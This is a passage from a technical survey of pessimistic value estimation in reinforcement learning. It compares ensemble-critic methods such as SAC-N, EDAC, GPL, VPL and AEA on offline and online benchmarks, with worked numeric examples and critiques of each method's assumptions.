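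In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2021) extended this argument to many steps. They bounded the loss by twice the sum of the widths along the path the best policy would take. Rashidinejad and colleagues, in a 2021 paper on offline learning and imitation, measured coverage by dividing how often a good policy would visit each state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the data. A pessimistic agent needs more data when the largest of these ratios is higher. The largest ratio is 1 when the data come from the good policy itself.

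By the same algebra, an agent that subtracts $c$ times the width, with $c$ at least 1, can lose up to $(1+c)\,b(a^*)$, where $b(a^*)$ is the width for the best action. If the penalty is ten times too large ($c = 10$), the loss is at most 0.11 when that width is 0.01, and at most 11 when it is 1. Offline over-pessimism should therefore do little harm when the data contain plenty of good behaviour, and much more when good actions are rare.

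These guarantees hold only if the penalty is at least as large as the error. Disagreement among neural network critics is not guaranteed to be that large, and it is zero wherever all the critics make the same error.

### When optimism does just as well

Xiao and colleagues (2021) reached a less one-sided result in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They studied rules that make a single choice from a finite list of actions after adding or subtracting some multiple of the confidence interval's width from each action's estimated value. Pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are all minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

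An example with two actions makes this less surprising. One action appears 10,000 times in the data and the other once, so their widths are 0.01 and 1. An optimistic agent picks the action with the highest $\hat q+b$, and by the same reasoning it can lose at most $2b(\hat a)$. The table gives the most that each agent can lose by picking the wrong action.

| Rule | The common action is best | The rare action is best |
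|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.02 | 2 |
| Neutral | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Optimistic | 2 | 0.02 |

Pessimism works very well when the best action is common in the dataset but poorly when it is rare, and the reverse is true of optimism. Someone who doesn't know which case applies has no reason to prefer either.

Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed a weighted criterion that accounts for how hard it is to predict the best action's value from the data. In the example, this means dividing each loss by the best action's width. The worst ratio is then 2 for the pessimistic rule, 101 for the neutral one and 200 for the optimistic one. Under this weighting, failures count for less when the best action appears only once, since any method would struggle there, and for more when the data made the best action easy to find.

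Whether that is the right criterion depends on where the data came from. Common actions are usually good in logs from a competent controller, but not necessarily in logs of random behaviour. The theoretical case for pessimism therefore assumes good data, which seems reasonable for most offline problems but may be wrong.

### SAC-N and its hundreds of critics

Large pessimistic ensembles became prominent in offline learning with An and colleagues' 2021 paper on SAC-N. The method has no term that ties the actor to the recorded actions, yet *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* lists its average score on nine D4RL running datasets as 92.6, compared with 79.7 for implicit Q-learning (IQL) and 78.1 for conservative Q-learning.

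It also needed many critics. The next table lists the number of critics for each dataset, with the score in parentheses. EDAC is An and colleagues' second method, and LB-SAC is the large-batch version that *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* introduced in 2022.

| Dataset | SAC-N | EDAC | LB-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 10 (67.5) | 10 (65.9) | 4 (71.5) |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 10 (63.9) | 10 (61.3) | 4 (64.3) |
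| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 10 (107.1) | 10 (106.3) | 8 (109.1) |
| Hopper, medium | 500 (100.3) | 50 (101.6) | 25 (100.7) |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 200 (101.8) | 50 (101.0) | 20 (101.6) |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 200 (110.1) | 50 (110.7) | 40 (110.9) |
| Walker2d, medium | 20 (87.9) | 10 (92.5) | 10 (90.1) |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 20 (78.7) | 10 (87.1) | 10 (79.9) |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 20 (116.7) | 10 (114.7) | 10 (113.4) |

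SAC-N also used 500 critics on Hopper's random and expert datasets. The number of critics, $N$, varies because researchers tuned it for each dataset. The table therefore shows roughly how much caution each dataset needed, but not how the score on a single dataset changes with $N$.

An ensemble of 500 critics is less pessimistic than its size suggests. If the critics' errors are independent and normal, going from 10 critics to 500 raises the expected penalty from 1.54σ to 3.04σ. Adding critics is therefore an inefficient way to increase the penalty, since it takes fifty times as many networks to roughly double it.

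### EDAC's diversity term

EDAC increases the critics' disagreement instead of their number. Its extra training term compares the slopes of the critics' estimates with respect to the action. Zheng (2025), in *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks*, reuses the term and writes it as

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos\big(\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\,\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two critics' estimates rise in the same direction and −1 when they rise in opposite directions. Training minimises the sum of these cosines over recorded states and actions, which pushes the slopes apart, and $\eta$ sets the strength of this effect.

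Critics with similar slopes barely disagree near the data. If the slopes have length 1 and an average cosine of $\bar c$, the squared disagreement one unit away from a recorded action on which the critics agree, added up over perpendicular directions, is

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,(1-\bar c).$$

For ten critics, lowering the average cosine from 0.9 to 0.5 raises this from 0.09 to 0.45. The disagreement grows by a factor of $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, which is slightly more than the penalty grows when SAC-N goes from 10 critics to 500. The extra penalty is also well placed, since it is zero at the recorded action and grows with distance from it.

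EDAC needed at most 50 critics and usually 10, with $\eta$ between 0 and 5, but using fewer networks saved little time. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* measured how long each method took to come within two points of its reported score. Over 18 datasets, EDAC averaged 167 minutes and SAC-N averaged 184. EDAC needs more updates, and each one requires calculating every critic's slope. On a dataset for the Ant robot, EDAC with 10 critics used more memory than SAC-N with 50.

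Zheng's attempt to reproduce EDAC suggests how much those updates matter. After a million steps, a third of what An and colleagues recommend, the reproduction scored 3.4 on HalfCheetah's expert data and 32.8 on Walker2d's, compared with published scores of 106.8 and 115.1. Zheng also used a newer version of the simulated robots, so training length may not explain the whole gap. Without the value estimates, the low scores are not enough to show excess pessimism.

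### Larger batches in place of more critics

LB-SAC is SAC-N with 10,000 recorded steps in each batch instead of 256. The learning rate increases in proportion to the square root of the batch size, from 0.0003 to about 0.0018. With the larger batches, 2 to 50 critics were enough. The average time to convergence fell to 50 minutes, and the average score over 18 datasets was 86.4, compared with 84.5 for SAC-N.

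To find out why, *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* tracked the ratio of the critics' disagreement about random actions to their disagreement about recorded ones. Disagreement about recorded actions settled during training, while disagreement about random actions kept growing for a very long time. Larger batches made the ratio grow faster. On two datasets, SAC-N with the same number of critics and ordinary batches reached the same ratio when it trained for 10 million steps instead of 1 million.

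An offline agent's caution therefore depends on both $N$ and how long it has trained. A small ensemble can become as cautious as a larger one with more training, and an ensemble size that suits one training length may be wrong for another. This complicates any comparison of ensemble sizes at a fixed number of steps.

When the learning rate was raised without enlarging the batch, the policy stopped improving on the dataset in question. Larger batches helped only up to a point, and going from 20,000 to 40,000 steps per batch yielded only a small gain in penalty.

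### Where more caution lowered offline scores

On one dataset, Hopper's medium data, LB-SAC could not match the other methods despite its larger batches, even with 50 critics. Adding layer normalisation, which raised the penalty on unfamiliar actions, solved the problem with only 25 critics. On HalfCheetah's medium data, an easier task, the same change lowered the score by almost 10 points, which *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* attributes to overly conservative policies.

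That is a fairly direct case of offline over-pessimism, though the evidence comes from one dataset and the normalisation may have changed other things about the critics. Layer normalisation also added caution here, whereas in online learning it tends to let an agent manage with less.

Zheng's own method, EDTD7, is a second case. It builds on TD7, a successor to TD3 that feeds its networks learned summaries of states and actions and, offline, gives the actor an incentive to imitate the recorded actions. Zheng kept that incentive and added EDAC's diversity term and an ensemble of ten critics, with the minimum in both places. Removing the ensemble made performance much worse, but doubling it to 20 critics did not reliably help. Zheng suggests that very large penalties don't suit some datasets. The results appear only as learning curves, so the effect of doubling is hard to judge. In theory it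 should be modest, since the expected penalty rises only from 1.54σ to 1.87σ.

EDTD7 used ten critics on every dataset, including the Hopper ones where EDAC needed 50. It scored 101.1 on Hopper's medium-replay data and 87.4 on the medium data, where results varied more (standard deviation 21). The incentive to imitate probably has some of the same effect as the extra critics in EDAC.

Zheng also replaced the minimum with the mean minus one standard deviation. For ten critics, this cuts the expected penalty to 0.97σ. The milder version did well on some datasets, but the minimum was more consistent overall. The milder version also lacked the diversity term, so the test doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

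Two results from earlier sections also show that too much caution can lower offline scores. Ghasemipour and colleagues' shared minimum did worse on 7 of 12 datasets with 64 critics than with 4, and Lin and colleagues' most pessimistic settings scored lowest on all three robots. Most of the offline losses, though, are far milder than the online collapse of ten-critic SAC-N on Ant.

### Caution about actions that are in the data

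If unseen actions cause the trouble, an agent could avoid evaluating them. IQL does this by learning a second function, $V(s)$, which estimates how good a state is from the recorded actions alone. It fits $V(s)$ to the critic's estimates with a squared error that gives weight $\tau$ to estimates above $V$ and $1-\tau$ to those below. With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the average of the estimates, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the highest of them. The critic's target is then $r+\gamma V(s')$, which doesn't use an action from the actor.

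Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVE*, found that such an agent can still overestimate badly. A high $\tau$ pulls $V$ toward the value of whichever recorded action the critic overrates, and the error returns to the critic through its target. They therefore train five to seven $V$ functions and use the lowest value in the target. On a small AntMaze dataset, training with a single $V$ was unstable at $\tau=0.99$, while an agent with six learned well.

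Lowering IQL's target by a constant, 20 or 40, instead of taking a minimum did not stop the overestimation. This fits the earlier point that subtracting the same amount from every value doesn't change the ranking of actions, whereas the minimum helps because it subtracts more where the estimators disagree.

A proof in the paper supports the design, but it assumes that the policy implied by $V$ stays fixed during training, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is untrue in practice. The penalty in their formula also depends on a matrix of the kind that Ghasemipour and colleagues analysed for shared targets. If that matrix has negative entries, the penalty could in principle become a bonus here too.

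ACTIVE's results are mixed. On Kitchen, a set of D4RL tasks in which a robot arm operates several kitchen fixtures, one version of ACTIVE scored between 66 and 74, while SAC-N scored 0 on all three datasets with either 20 or 40 critics. Chen and colleagues describe the SAC-N runs as diverging rapidly but don't say whether the values went up or down. On HalfCheetah's medium data, however, ACTIVE reached only 52.3, compared with EDAC's 65.9. Chen and colleagues suspect that critics trained only on recorded actions generalise only to similar actions, so large improvements require evaluating new ones.

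On one dataset, Walker2d medium-replay, they switched from the minimum to the mean because it did better. With five estimators and little exposure to unseen actions, even a moderate penalty was apparently too large there.

### Caution when choosing among candidates

A penalty can also be applied only after training. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an IQL-style agent whose actor can represent several distinct good actions for the same state. To act, the agent generates 1,024 candidate actions plus its most likely one, and takes the one with the highest score. The score is a lower confidence bound (LCB) plus a bonus for candidates that resemble the recorded behaviour.

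Choosing from so many candidates invites the optimizer's curse. If the scores of 1,024 candidates had independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the highest error would average about 3.2σ. Real candidates resemble one another, so the actual average is lower, but it still rises with the number of candidates. The LCB counters this by lowering the scores of candidates that the critics disagree about.

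The best pessimism weight was 1 on the running tasks and on Maze2D, a set of mazes where the robot is a simple ball, and 3.5 on AntMaze. A weight of 3.5 is less drastic here than it would be in a target, because this penalty never reaches the critics and can't accumulate. MSG could use weights of 4 and 8 for the same reason.

Wang and colleagues then removed each part of the score in turn, without retraining. The table shows how the score changed on selected datasets.

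| Dataset | Full score | Without the LCB's penalty | Without the resemblance bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium, play | 76.5 | −37.1 | −56.5 |
| AntMaze, medium, diverse | 6.0 | 0.0 | +68.1 |
| AntMaze, small, diverse | 52.4 | −9.1 | −31.4 |
| Maze2D, large | 68.7 | −8.7 | −68.7 |
| Maze2D, small | 154.1 | −3.5 | −154.1 |
| Hopper, medium | 74.9 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 87.0 | −1.7 | −2.0 |

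Removing the LCB's penalty lowered the overall average only from 76.9 to 74.8, and it never raised a score by more than half a point. There is therefore little sign that this use of an LCB is over-cautious, or that it matters much outside a few mazes. The resemblance bonus, which keeps the agent near its data, matters more. Removing it raised the score on one dataset from 6 to 74, so this kind of caution can do as much damage as caution about disagreement.

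The AntMaze ablations deserve some distrust because they start from a much weaker agent than the headline result. The paper's main comparison lists 82.7 for the medium diverse maze after a search over settings, compared with 6.0 in the ablations.

In the main comparison, SAC-N and EDAC score 0 on all six AntMaze datasets, as other papers have found. But on Maze2D, SAC-N has the highest average of any method listed, 141.3, against 88.9 for GEM and 46.2 for IQL. Maze navigation alone is therefore not enough to make a shared minimum fail. Something about steering a four-legged robot through a maze, or about the data recorded from it, must contribute.

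### From a fixed dataset to new experience

Many practical systems learn from recorded data first and then improve by acting. The penalty that protected learning in the first stage is partly unnecessary in the second, because the agent can try actions whose values are uncertain.

Suppose the recorded action is worth 100, but the critics' pessimistic estimate is 70. If they value an untried action worth 120 at only 50, the agent has no reason to try it. If random exploration leads the agent to an action worth 85, the new data may bring the critics' estimate for that action to 85 while their estimate for the recorded action is still 70. The agent will then prefer the worse action. Removing the penalty does not fix this immediately, because the accumulated error fades slowly. Methods that adapt the penalty's weight during training try to manage this change.

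In *DF-ExpEnse*, Luo, Sun and Song (2026) study the second stage on its own. They start from a diffusion policy, a network trained to imitate demonstrations that produces actions by gradually removing noise. DSRL, the method they mainly build on, leaves that network unchanged and trains a SAC agent to choose its input noise. The critics can start from random weights, so the caution inherited from the first stage is in the imitation policy rather than in the critics' value estimates.

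DF-ExpEnse changes only how DSRL collects data:

1. It samples three candidate actions, one of them from the original diffusion policy.
2. It scores each by the minimum of the critics' estimates plus 0.5 times their disagreement.
3. When several robots run in parallel, it rescales both parts of the score using the candidates of the whole group.
4. It carries out the candidate with the highest score.

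The targets and the actor's objective still use the plain minimum. Before the rescaling, the exploration score is also pessimistic. For ten critics with independent normal errors, it is on average 1.08σ below the mean, because adding half the disagreement offsets less than a third of the minimum's penalty. The rescaling can make the agent bolder or more cautious, depending on how much the values and the disagreement vary across the group.

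Luo and colleagues enlarged DSRL's ensemble from two critics to ten for most tasks. On Walker2D, DF-ExpEnse kept a high reward with ten critics, but plain DSRL "seemed to collapse" with the other settings unchanged. They therefore used two critics for both methods in the published comparison, and DF-ExpEnse still performed better.

The two methods train their critics in the same way, so the difference must start with the data they collect. This doesn't establish that over-pessimism caused the collapse or that better exploration prevented it. Luo and colleagues report no value estimates for those runs, so it is unclear whether the estimates were too low. The other settings suited two critics and might have needed retuning for ten for reasons unrelated to pessimism. DF-ExpEnse could also have avoided the collapse because the original policy supplies one of its candidates, which keeps some competent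 behaviour in the data whatever the critics estimate.

A related comparison points towards that last possibility. Max-Q, a version that picks the candidate with the highest minimum value estimate, has no bonus for disagreement and no candidate from the original policy. It did worse than plain DSRL on the harder arm-manipulation tasks, and with 16 robots in parallel it collapsed in all three runs. Choosing data by a cautious estimate was thus harmful on these tasks. Adding a candidate from the original policy removed much of the harm, although Max-Q still did worse than full DF-ExpEnse.

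More critics sometimes helped. On a task where the arm has to move a can, DF-ExpEnse learned much more slowly with two critics than with ten, and five did about as well as ten. Luo and colleagues think two critics give too noisy a measure of disagreement to guide exploration.

They also replaced the minimum with the mean in the exploration score, which turns it into an ordinary upper confidence bound. This made no substantial difference on four tasks with three seeds each. The ablation only tests how to choose which of three candidates to try, so it can't show whether the minimum over ten critics was too cautious in the targets or in the actor's objective.

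## Methods that adjust the pessimism during training

The right amount of pessimism differs between tasks and can change within a single run. Cetin and Celiktutan measured the bias in the value estimates of two versions of SAC, one with no penalty in its targets and one with a fixed penalty about as large as the minimum of two critics would give. Both versions had four critics and made 20 updates per step. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers compared the critics' estimates with the returns of ten evaluation episodes. Over ten runs in three environments, the bias varied with the task, the penalty, the stage of training and the random seed.

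A pessimism weight that is right on average will be too cautious in some runs and not cautious enough in others. In tests by Nauman and colleagues, a pessimistic agent did best on a humanoid task and an optimistic one did best on a hopper task. Choosing the right agent could raise returns more than making extra updates per step or periodically resetting all the networks, two popular ways to speed up learning.

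Adjusting the pessimism during training requires evidence that the value estimates are too high or too low. The true values are unknown, so each method uses a substitute for them, and the methods differ mainly in which substitute they use.

### Early methods

Kuznetsov and co-authors proposed truncated quantile critics (TQC) in 2020. Its critics predict the distribution of possible returns as a list of quantiles, and the method drops a fixed fraction of the highest quantiles before computing the target. If the quantiles are 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, their mean is 10, and dropping the highest lowers it to 8. The penalty grows with the spread of the predictions, but the fraction dropped stays constant during training and, as Werge and colleagues note, needs tuning for each task. If the spread in this example comes from chance variation in the returns, 10 is the correct value and the truncated target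 is too low.

*Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* by Wang, Lin and Zhang proposes AdaEQ, an algorithm that changes how many critics the minimum is taken over. It uses more critics when measured errors suggest overestimation and fewer when they suggest underestimation. Returns the agent has collected are good evidence of these errors, but returns from a few episodes are noisy and soon out of date. The adjustment is also coarse, since going from two critics to three raises the expected penalty by about half.

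Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP), by Moskovitz and co-authors (2021), treats the choice of β as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks from a few options and learns which gives the highest average reward. The options are two levels of caution, and the reward is the change in return from one episode to the next. TOP doesn't measure bias. Returns can rise because the policy was already improving or because an episode went well by chance, and the bandit's estimate for whichever option was in use then rises too. The bandit gets only one reward per episode, which limits how many options it can compare.

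On-policy Pessimism Learning (OPL), also from 2021, estimates the current bias from recent experience. It sums the actual rewards over a few recent steps, adds the critics' estimate of the remaining return, and compares the total with what the critics predicted. This uses more real rewards than a one-step target, but the comparison still depends partly on the critics.

Realistic Actor-Critic avoids the measurement problem by training policies for many values of β at once, but it still requires a way to choose which policy acts.

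### Generalized Pessimism Learning

Cetin and Celiktutan's Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL) applies a penalty of β times the mean pairwise difference between critics, and adjusts β after every critic update. Setting β = 0.5 reproduces the minimum of two critics. Both the target and the actor's objective use this penalty.

The method treats β as a dual variable, a term from constrained optimisation for a multiplier that keeps changing until a constraint holds. The constraint here is that the targets should have an average bias of zero. GPL estimates the bias from the temporal-difference error, the gap between a target and the critics' current estimate:

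$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y_\beta - Q(s,a)\,\big],$$

where η is the step size. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws a batch from the replay buffer and samples the current actor's action in each next state.
2. It computes the targets $y_\beta$ with the current β and trains the critics on them.
3. It averages the gap between the targets and the critics' estimates for the recorded actions.
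4. It raises β if the targets were higher on average, and lowers β if they were lower.

If the estimates average 100 and the targets 103, β goes up, because GPL treats the gap as overestimation. The target includes the value of an action that the current actor has just chosen, and the actor tends to choose actions that the critics overrate. The recorded action was chosen earlier, so the critics' current errors had less influence on that choice. GPL assumes that the estimates for recorded actions are right on average, so it attributes the whole gap to the target.

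Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that this may be false for neural networks. If the first targets are biased, the critics learn some of that bias, which then affects both the targets and the estimates being compared. The comparison can also mislead when the agent improves quickly. True values then rise faster than the critics can track, so targets can exceed estimates without any overestimation, and GPL becomes more cautious as a result.

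The results were still strong. The table compares GPL with two methods that use a fixed rule, after only 100,000 steps of experience. All three made 20 critic updates per step, and the scores are averages over five seeds.

| Robot | SAC, two critics | REDQ, ten critics | GPL, ten critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,694 | 3,007 | 3,386 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,822 | 5,625 | 9,685 |
| Walker2d | 2,101 | 1,937 | 3,662 |
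| Ant | 482 | 3,160 | 4,933 |
| Humanoid | 493 | 1,460 | 5,155 |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learned weight, because GPL also used a newer critic network design, though Cetin and Celiktutan found this made only a small difference. They also ran a better test, freezing β at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 on Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid while keeping the rest of GPL unchanged. Learning β gave better results for every starting value on all three robots, and freezing it brought performance much closer to REDQ's.

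They then averaged the final β from the three best runs on each robot, which gave 0.34 for Walker2d, 0.53 for Ant and 0.86 for Humanoid. With β frozen at these values, the agents did much better than with one value for all tasks, and their final performance on Walker2d and Humanoid was close to GPL's. GPL's advantage therefore seems to come more from finding the right level of pessimism for each task than from changing it during a run. The value for Humanoid is well above the 0.5 that matches the minimum of two critics, so an adaptive method can end up more pessimistic than that minimum.

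β moved slowly in these runs and often hadn't settled by the end. GPL did best when it started near the value it was heading towards. In practice, then, the starting value still matters.

When Cetin and Celiktutan compared the critics' estimates with actual returns, the bias under GPL stayed much closer to zero than under either fixed rule and fluctuated less. They also trained GPL with 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 critics, and performance improved with each increase until it levelled off. This is further evidence that a large ensemble is harmless when its size doesn't determine how pessimistic the estimates are.

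Cetin and Celiktutan also replaced GPL's rule with TOP's bandit, which could choose between β = 0 and β = √2. The bandit matched GPL on Humanoid, where it quickly settled on √2, but did much worse on Walker2d and Ant. They attribute this to slow, noisy feedback. The two options may also have hurt the bandit's performance, because the best frozen values for all three robots lie between them. Cetin and Celiktutan chose √2 to match TOP's pessimistic setting, but it is 2.8 times the weight that reproduces the minimum of two estimates.

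### Annealing the actor's pessimism

Cetin and Celiktutan also combined GPL with pessimism annealing, the temporary cut in the actor's β described earlier. The cut, λ, falls steadily from 0.5 to 0 over the first 500,000 steps. GPL starts with β = 0.5, so the actor starts with no penalty. The targets keep the full penalty throughout.

Cetin and Celiktutan tested this by adding GPL to DrQv2, a leading method that normally takes the minimum of two critics, on 12 Control Suite tasks in which the agent learns from images. After 3 million frames, the average score was 671 for DrQv2, 720 with GPL, and 744 with GPL and annealing. More than half of the gain from annealing comes from Walker-run, where the score rose from 618 to 782. GPL's standard deviation on that task was 298 over five seeds, so a few bad runs may explain much of the difference. On the MuJoCo robots, annealing helped slightly in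 two of three cases. Doubling the initial λ slowed learning in the first half of training, as expected if the actor spends longer on actions that the critics merely disagree about.

### Adjusting the weight on held-out data

GPL uses the same recorded steps to train the critics and to adjust β. Training pulls the critics' estimates towards the targets for those steps, so the gap between them shrinks even if the critics are only memorising. Nauman and colleagues therefore set some data aside. Their method, Validation Pessimism Learning (VPL), puts about one step in 32 into a separate validation buffer, which the critics and the actor never train on. After each critic update, it changes β to reduce the squared error on a batch from that buffer:

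$$\big(\mu(s,a) - r - \gamma\,[\,\mu(s',a') - \beta\, s(s',a')\,]\big)^2.$$

For simplicity, the formula leaves out SAC's reward for randomness. The gradient with respect to β is $2\gamma\,(\mu - y)\,s(s',a')$, where $y$ is the target. VPL therefore lowers β when targets fall below estimates, as GPL does, but gives more weight to steps where the critics disagree about the next action's value.

This can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the critics value two held-out actions at 50 each. The target for one is 52, with a disagreement of 0.5 about the next action. The target for the other is 49, with a disagreement of 4. The targets are 0.5 too high on average, so GPL's rule would raise β. VPL would lower β instead, because raising it by 0.1 would lower the first target by only 0.05 but the second, which is already too low, by 0.4.

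Nauman and colleagues compared VPL with GPL, OPL, TOP and an unadjusted version of SAC on 20 tasks, half from the Control Suite and half from MetaWorld, with ten seeds each. All the agents had two critics. Overall, VPL outperformed unadjusted SAC by 48% with two updates per step and by 27% with 16. Its value estimates also had the lowest error when checked against rewards from rollouts. VPL did particularly well on robot-arm tasks such as assembly, where the other methods failed.

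Holding data back did surprisingly little harm. To isolate its effect, Nauman and colleagues trained agents that set data aside but didn't use it. Agents that held out a 128th, a 32nd or an eighth of the data caught up with the ordinary version by the end of a million steps, but those that held out half did not. Holding data back matters more when experience is scarce, and they warn about runs shorter than 250,000 steps.

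The comparison is weaker evidence about GPL as Cetin and Celiktutan designed it, because their version had ten critics and a step size of 0.1 for β, while the rerun had two critics and a step size of 0.00005. Nauman and colleagues chose that step size by testing the same four values for GPL, OPL and VPL, which is fair, but the largest was 0.05, so they did not test the original 0.1. VPL's performance also depended less on the step size than GPL's or OPL's did, which is useful when the best step size isn't known in advance.

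Cetin and Celiktutan also tried adjusting β to minimise the squared gap, but found that this changed β too aggressively and made training unstable on all three robots. VPL minimises nearly the same quantity successfully, perhaps because it uses held-out data, a much smaller step size or a smaller ensemble. No experiment has separated these possible causes.

Like GPL, VPL assumes that the critics are right on average about recorded actions. According to the 2025 proceedings version, this may limit the method when the policy changes quickly or acts very randomly, because recorded actions then resemble current ones less. Held-out data can reveal that the critics have memorised their training steps, but not errors the critics also make on new steps, because the same critics produce the targets for held-out steps.

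### Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation

Werge and colleagues learn one weight for the target and another for the actor. Both multiply the mean pairwise difference, and the sign convention is the reverse of the one used so far: a negative weight is cautious and a positive one optimistic. Their algorithm, Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation (AEA), uses

$$y = r + \gamma\,(\bar\mu + \bar\kappa\,\bar\delta), \qquad \tilde Q = \mu + \kappa\,\delta.$$

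Here $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\delta$ are the mean and the pairwise difference of the target networks' estimates for the next action, and $\mu$ and $\delta$ are the same quantities for the current critics' estimates for the recorded action. The target's weight $\bar\kappa$ starts at −0.8 and the actor's weight $\kappa$ at 0.

After each step in the environment, the algorithm checks for every item in a batch whether $\tilde Q$ is above or below $y$, scores it +1 or −1, and averages the scores. With $m$ for that average and a step size of 0.1, the updates are

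$$\bar\kappa \leftarrow \bar\kappa + 0.1\,\gamma\, m, \qquad \kappa \leftarrow \kappa - 0.1\, m.$$

Take one recorded step with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99. The target networks value the next action at 100 on average and differ by 5, so the target is $1 + 0.99\,(100 - 0.8\times5) = 96.04$. The current critics value the recorded action at 98 and differ by 4. With $\kappa=0$, the actor's estimate is 98. It is above the target, so this step scores +1. Suppose 160 of the 256 steps in the batch score +1 and 96 score −1. The average is 0.25, which gives

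$$\bar\kappa = -0.8 + 0.1\times0.99\times0.25 \approx -0.775, \qquad \kappa = 0 - 0.1\times0.25 = -0.025.$$

The target for this step rises to 96.16 and the actor's estimate falls to 97.9, so the gap shrinks from 1.96 to 1.74. The implementation also keeps both weights between −1 and 1, a limit omitted from this example. Counting signs makes the update independent of the reward scale, so the same step size can work for every task. Werge and colleagues used the same settings for all 14 of their tasks.

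The learned weight was usually negative (cautious) for the target and neutral or optimistic for the actor. Its size varied by task, and the target's weight fluctuated more at 20 updates per step. Werge and colleagues take these results as evidence that the target and the actor need separate levels of caution.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two weights can't move independently. Every update pushes them in opposite directions, and if the limits at −1 and 1 are ignored, $\bar\kappa+\gamma\kappa$ stays at its starting value of −0.8. An optimistic actor weight therefore goes with a target weight below −0.8, whatever the task requires. The rule stops moving the weights when equal numbers of steps score +1 and −1. This single condition can't determine two weights, so their final values depend partly on their starting values. Werge and colleagues found that the starting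 weight affected learning, particularly at 20 updates per step, though no starting value they tried made a run collapse.

AEA earned a higher return than REDQ on 10 of the 14 tasks with ten critics, by a very wide margin on Hopper-stand, but on only 4 with two critics. Werge and colleagues say that fixing the weights consistently lowers performance, but they support this with the results of SAC-N and REDQ, which differ from AEA in more than whether the weights adapt. AEA's initial target weight gives an expected penalty of 0.90σ, between REDQ's 0.56σ and the 1.54σ of a ten-critic minimum. An agent with the weights frozen at −0.8 and 0 might do nearly as well, and comparing it with AEA would show how much learning the weights contributes.

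### What agreement between two estimates can show

GPL, VPL and AEA all compare a target with an estimate from the same critics, and the two can match even when both are wrong. In the earlier example with a reward of 1 per step and a penalty of 1.54 per update, the estimate settles at about −52 instead of 100. The target is then $1+0.99\,(-52.46-1.54)$, which is also about −52. The gap between them is zero, so none of the three rules would change its weight, although the estimate is off by 152.

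The gap between the target and the estimate is a much better signal early in training. If the estimate starts at the true value of 100, the first penalised target is 98.5, and all three rules correctly reduce the penalty. The rules detect drift in the estimate, so they can keep a small bias small if the weight changes quickly enough. This is consistent with the low bias that Cetin and Celiktutan measured under GPL. Once the critics have absorbed an error, the gap closes and the rules can no longer detect it. Worse, if something then reduced the penalty, the targets would rise above the estimates and GPL would raise β again.

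Werge and colleagues prove that AEA's targets become unbiased, but the proof needs assumptions that don't hold for real critics. One is that the gap between the actor's estimate and the unpenalised target is symmetric around its average, which lets AEA count the signs of the gaps instead of averaging them. Suppose the actor's estimate is 100 at each of ten steps, nine of the targets are 101, and the tenth, where the robot is about to fall, is 80. The targets average 98.9, so they are too low overall. But nine of the ten are above the estimate, so AEA makes the target more cautious. GPL, which averages the gaps, would make it less cautious.

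The proof also assumes that the average gap is the same whether the critics agree or disagree. This is hard to reconcile with the reason for penalising disagreement, which is that overestimation tends to be larger where critics disagree. Werge and colleagues justify the assumption for very wide networks with independent normal errors and say it holds only approximately for ordinary networks.

The result that the target's error shrinks to zero as the ensemble grows also depends on the critics' errors being independent. Critics that share a replay buffer make correlated errors, so some of the error remains however many critics there are. The unbiasedness result covers only weights within the stability limit, which is about 0.009 for ten critics. In the experiments, AEA's weight starts at −0.8 and may go to −1, which is far outside this range.

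The average bias can be zero while the errors in individual states are large, because the same penalty weight applies to every state. Suppose the critics' mean is 2 too high in half the states, where their pairwise difference is 1, and correct in the other half, where the difference is 3. Subtracting 0.5 times the difference makes the average bias zero, but it leaves the estimates 1.5 too high in the first half and 1.5 too low in the second. The agent now overrates the first half relative to the second by 3, compared with 2 without the penalty. Adjusting the weight until the average bias is zero can therefore make the ranking of actions worse.

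Comparisons with actual returns avoid the circularity, which favors the kind of signal AdaEQ uses, despite the noise. An algorithm could adjust its weight from the critics' internal gap at every update and occasionally check it against returns. At a minimum, researchers who test these methods should report the bias relative to actual returns, as Cetin and Celiktutan and Nauman and colleagues did.

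### An extra penalty on top of the minimum

Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, propose a simpler rule called Ensemble Std. It takes the minimum of the critics' estimates and then subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\big(\min_i Q_i - \alpha s\big).$$

They describe the penalty as adaptive because it is larger where the critics disagree more. The same is true of any lower confidence bound, and α stays fixed during training. With two critics, the rule is a lower confidence bound with β = 1 + α, if the standard deviation uses the divisor $N$. The rule does not check whether the targets are already too low. Like the minimum, it also becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. With ten critics, α = 1 and independent normal errors, the expected penalty is 2.46σ.

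Soffair and Katz added the rule to TD3 and SAC on six MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds each and α between 0.1 and 1. Average returns improved at every α tested, and α = 0.2 did best, with average gains of 18.5% over TD3 and 18.8% over SAC. This is a counterexample to the view that the minimum of two critics is generally too cautious, and it agrees with other results on MuJoCo, where caution tends to help.

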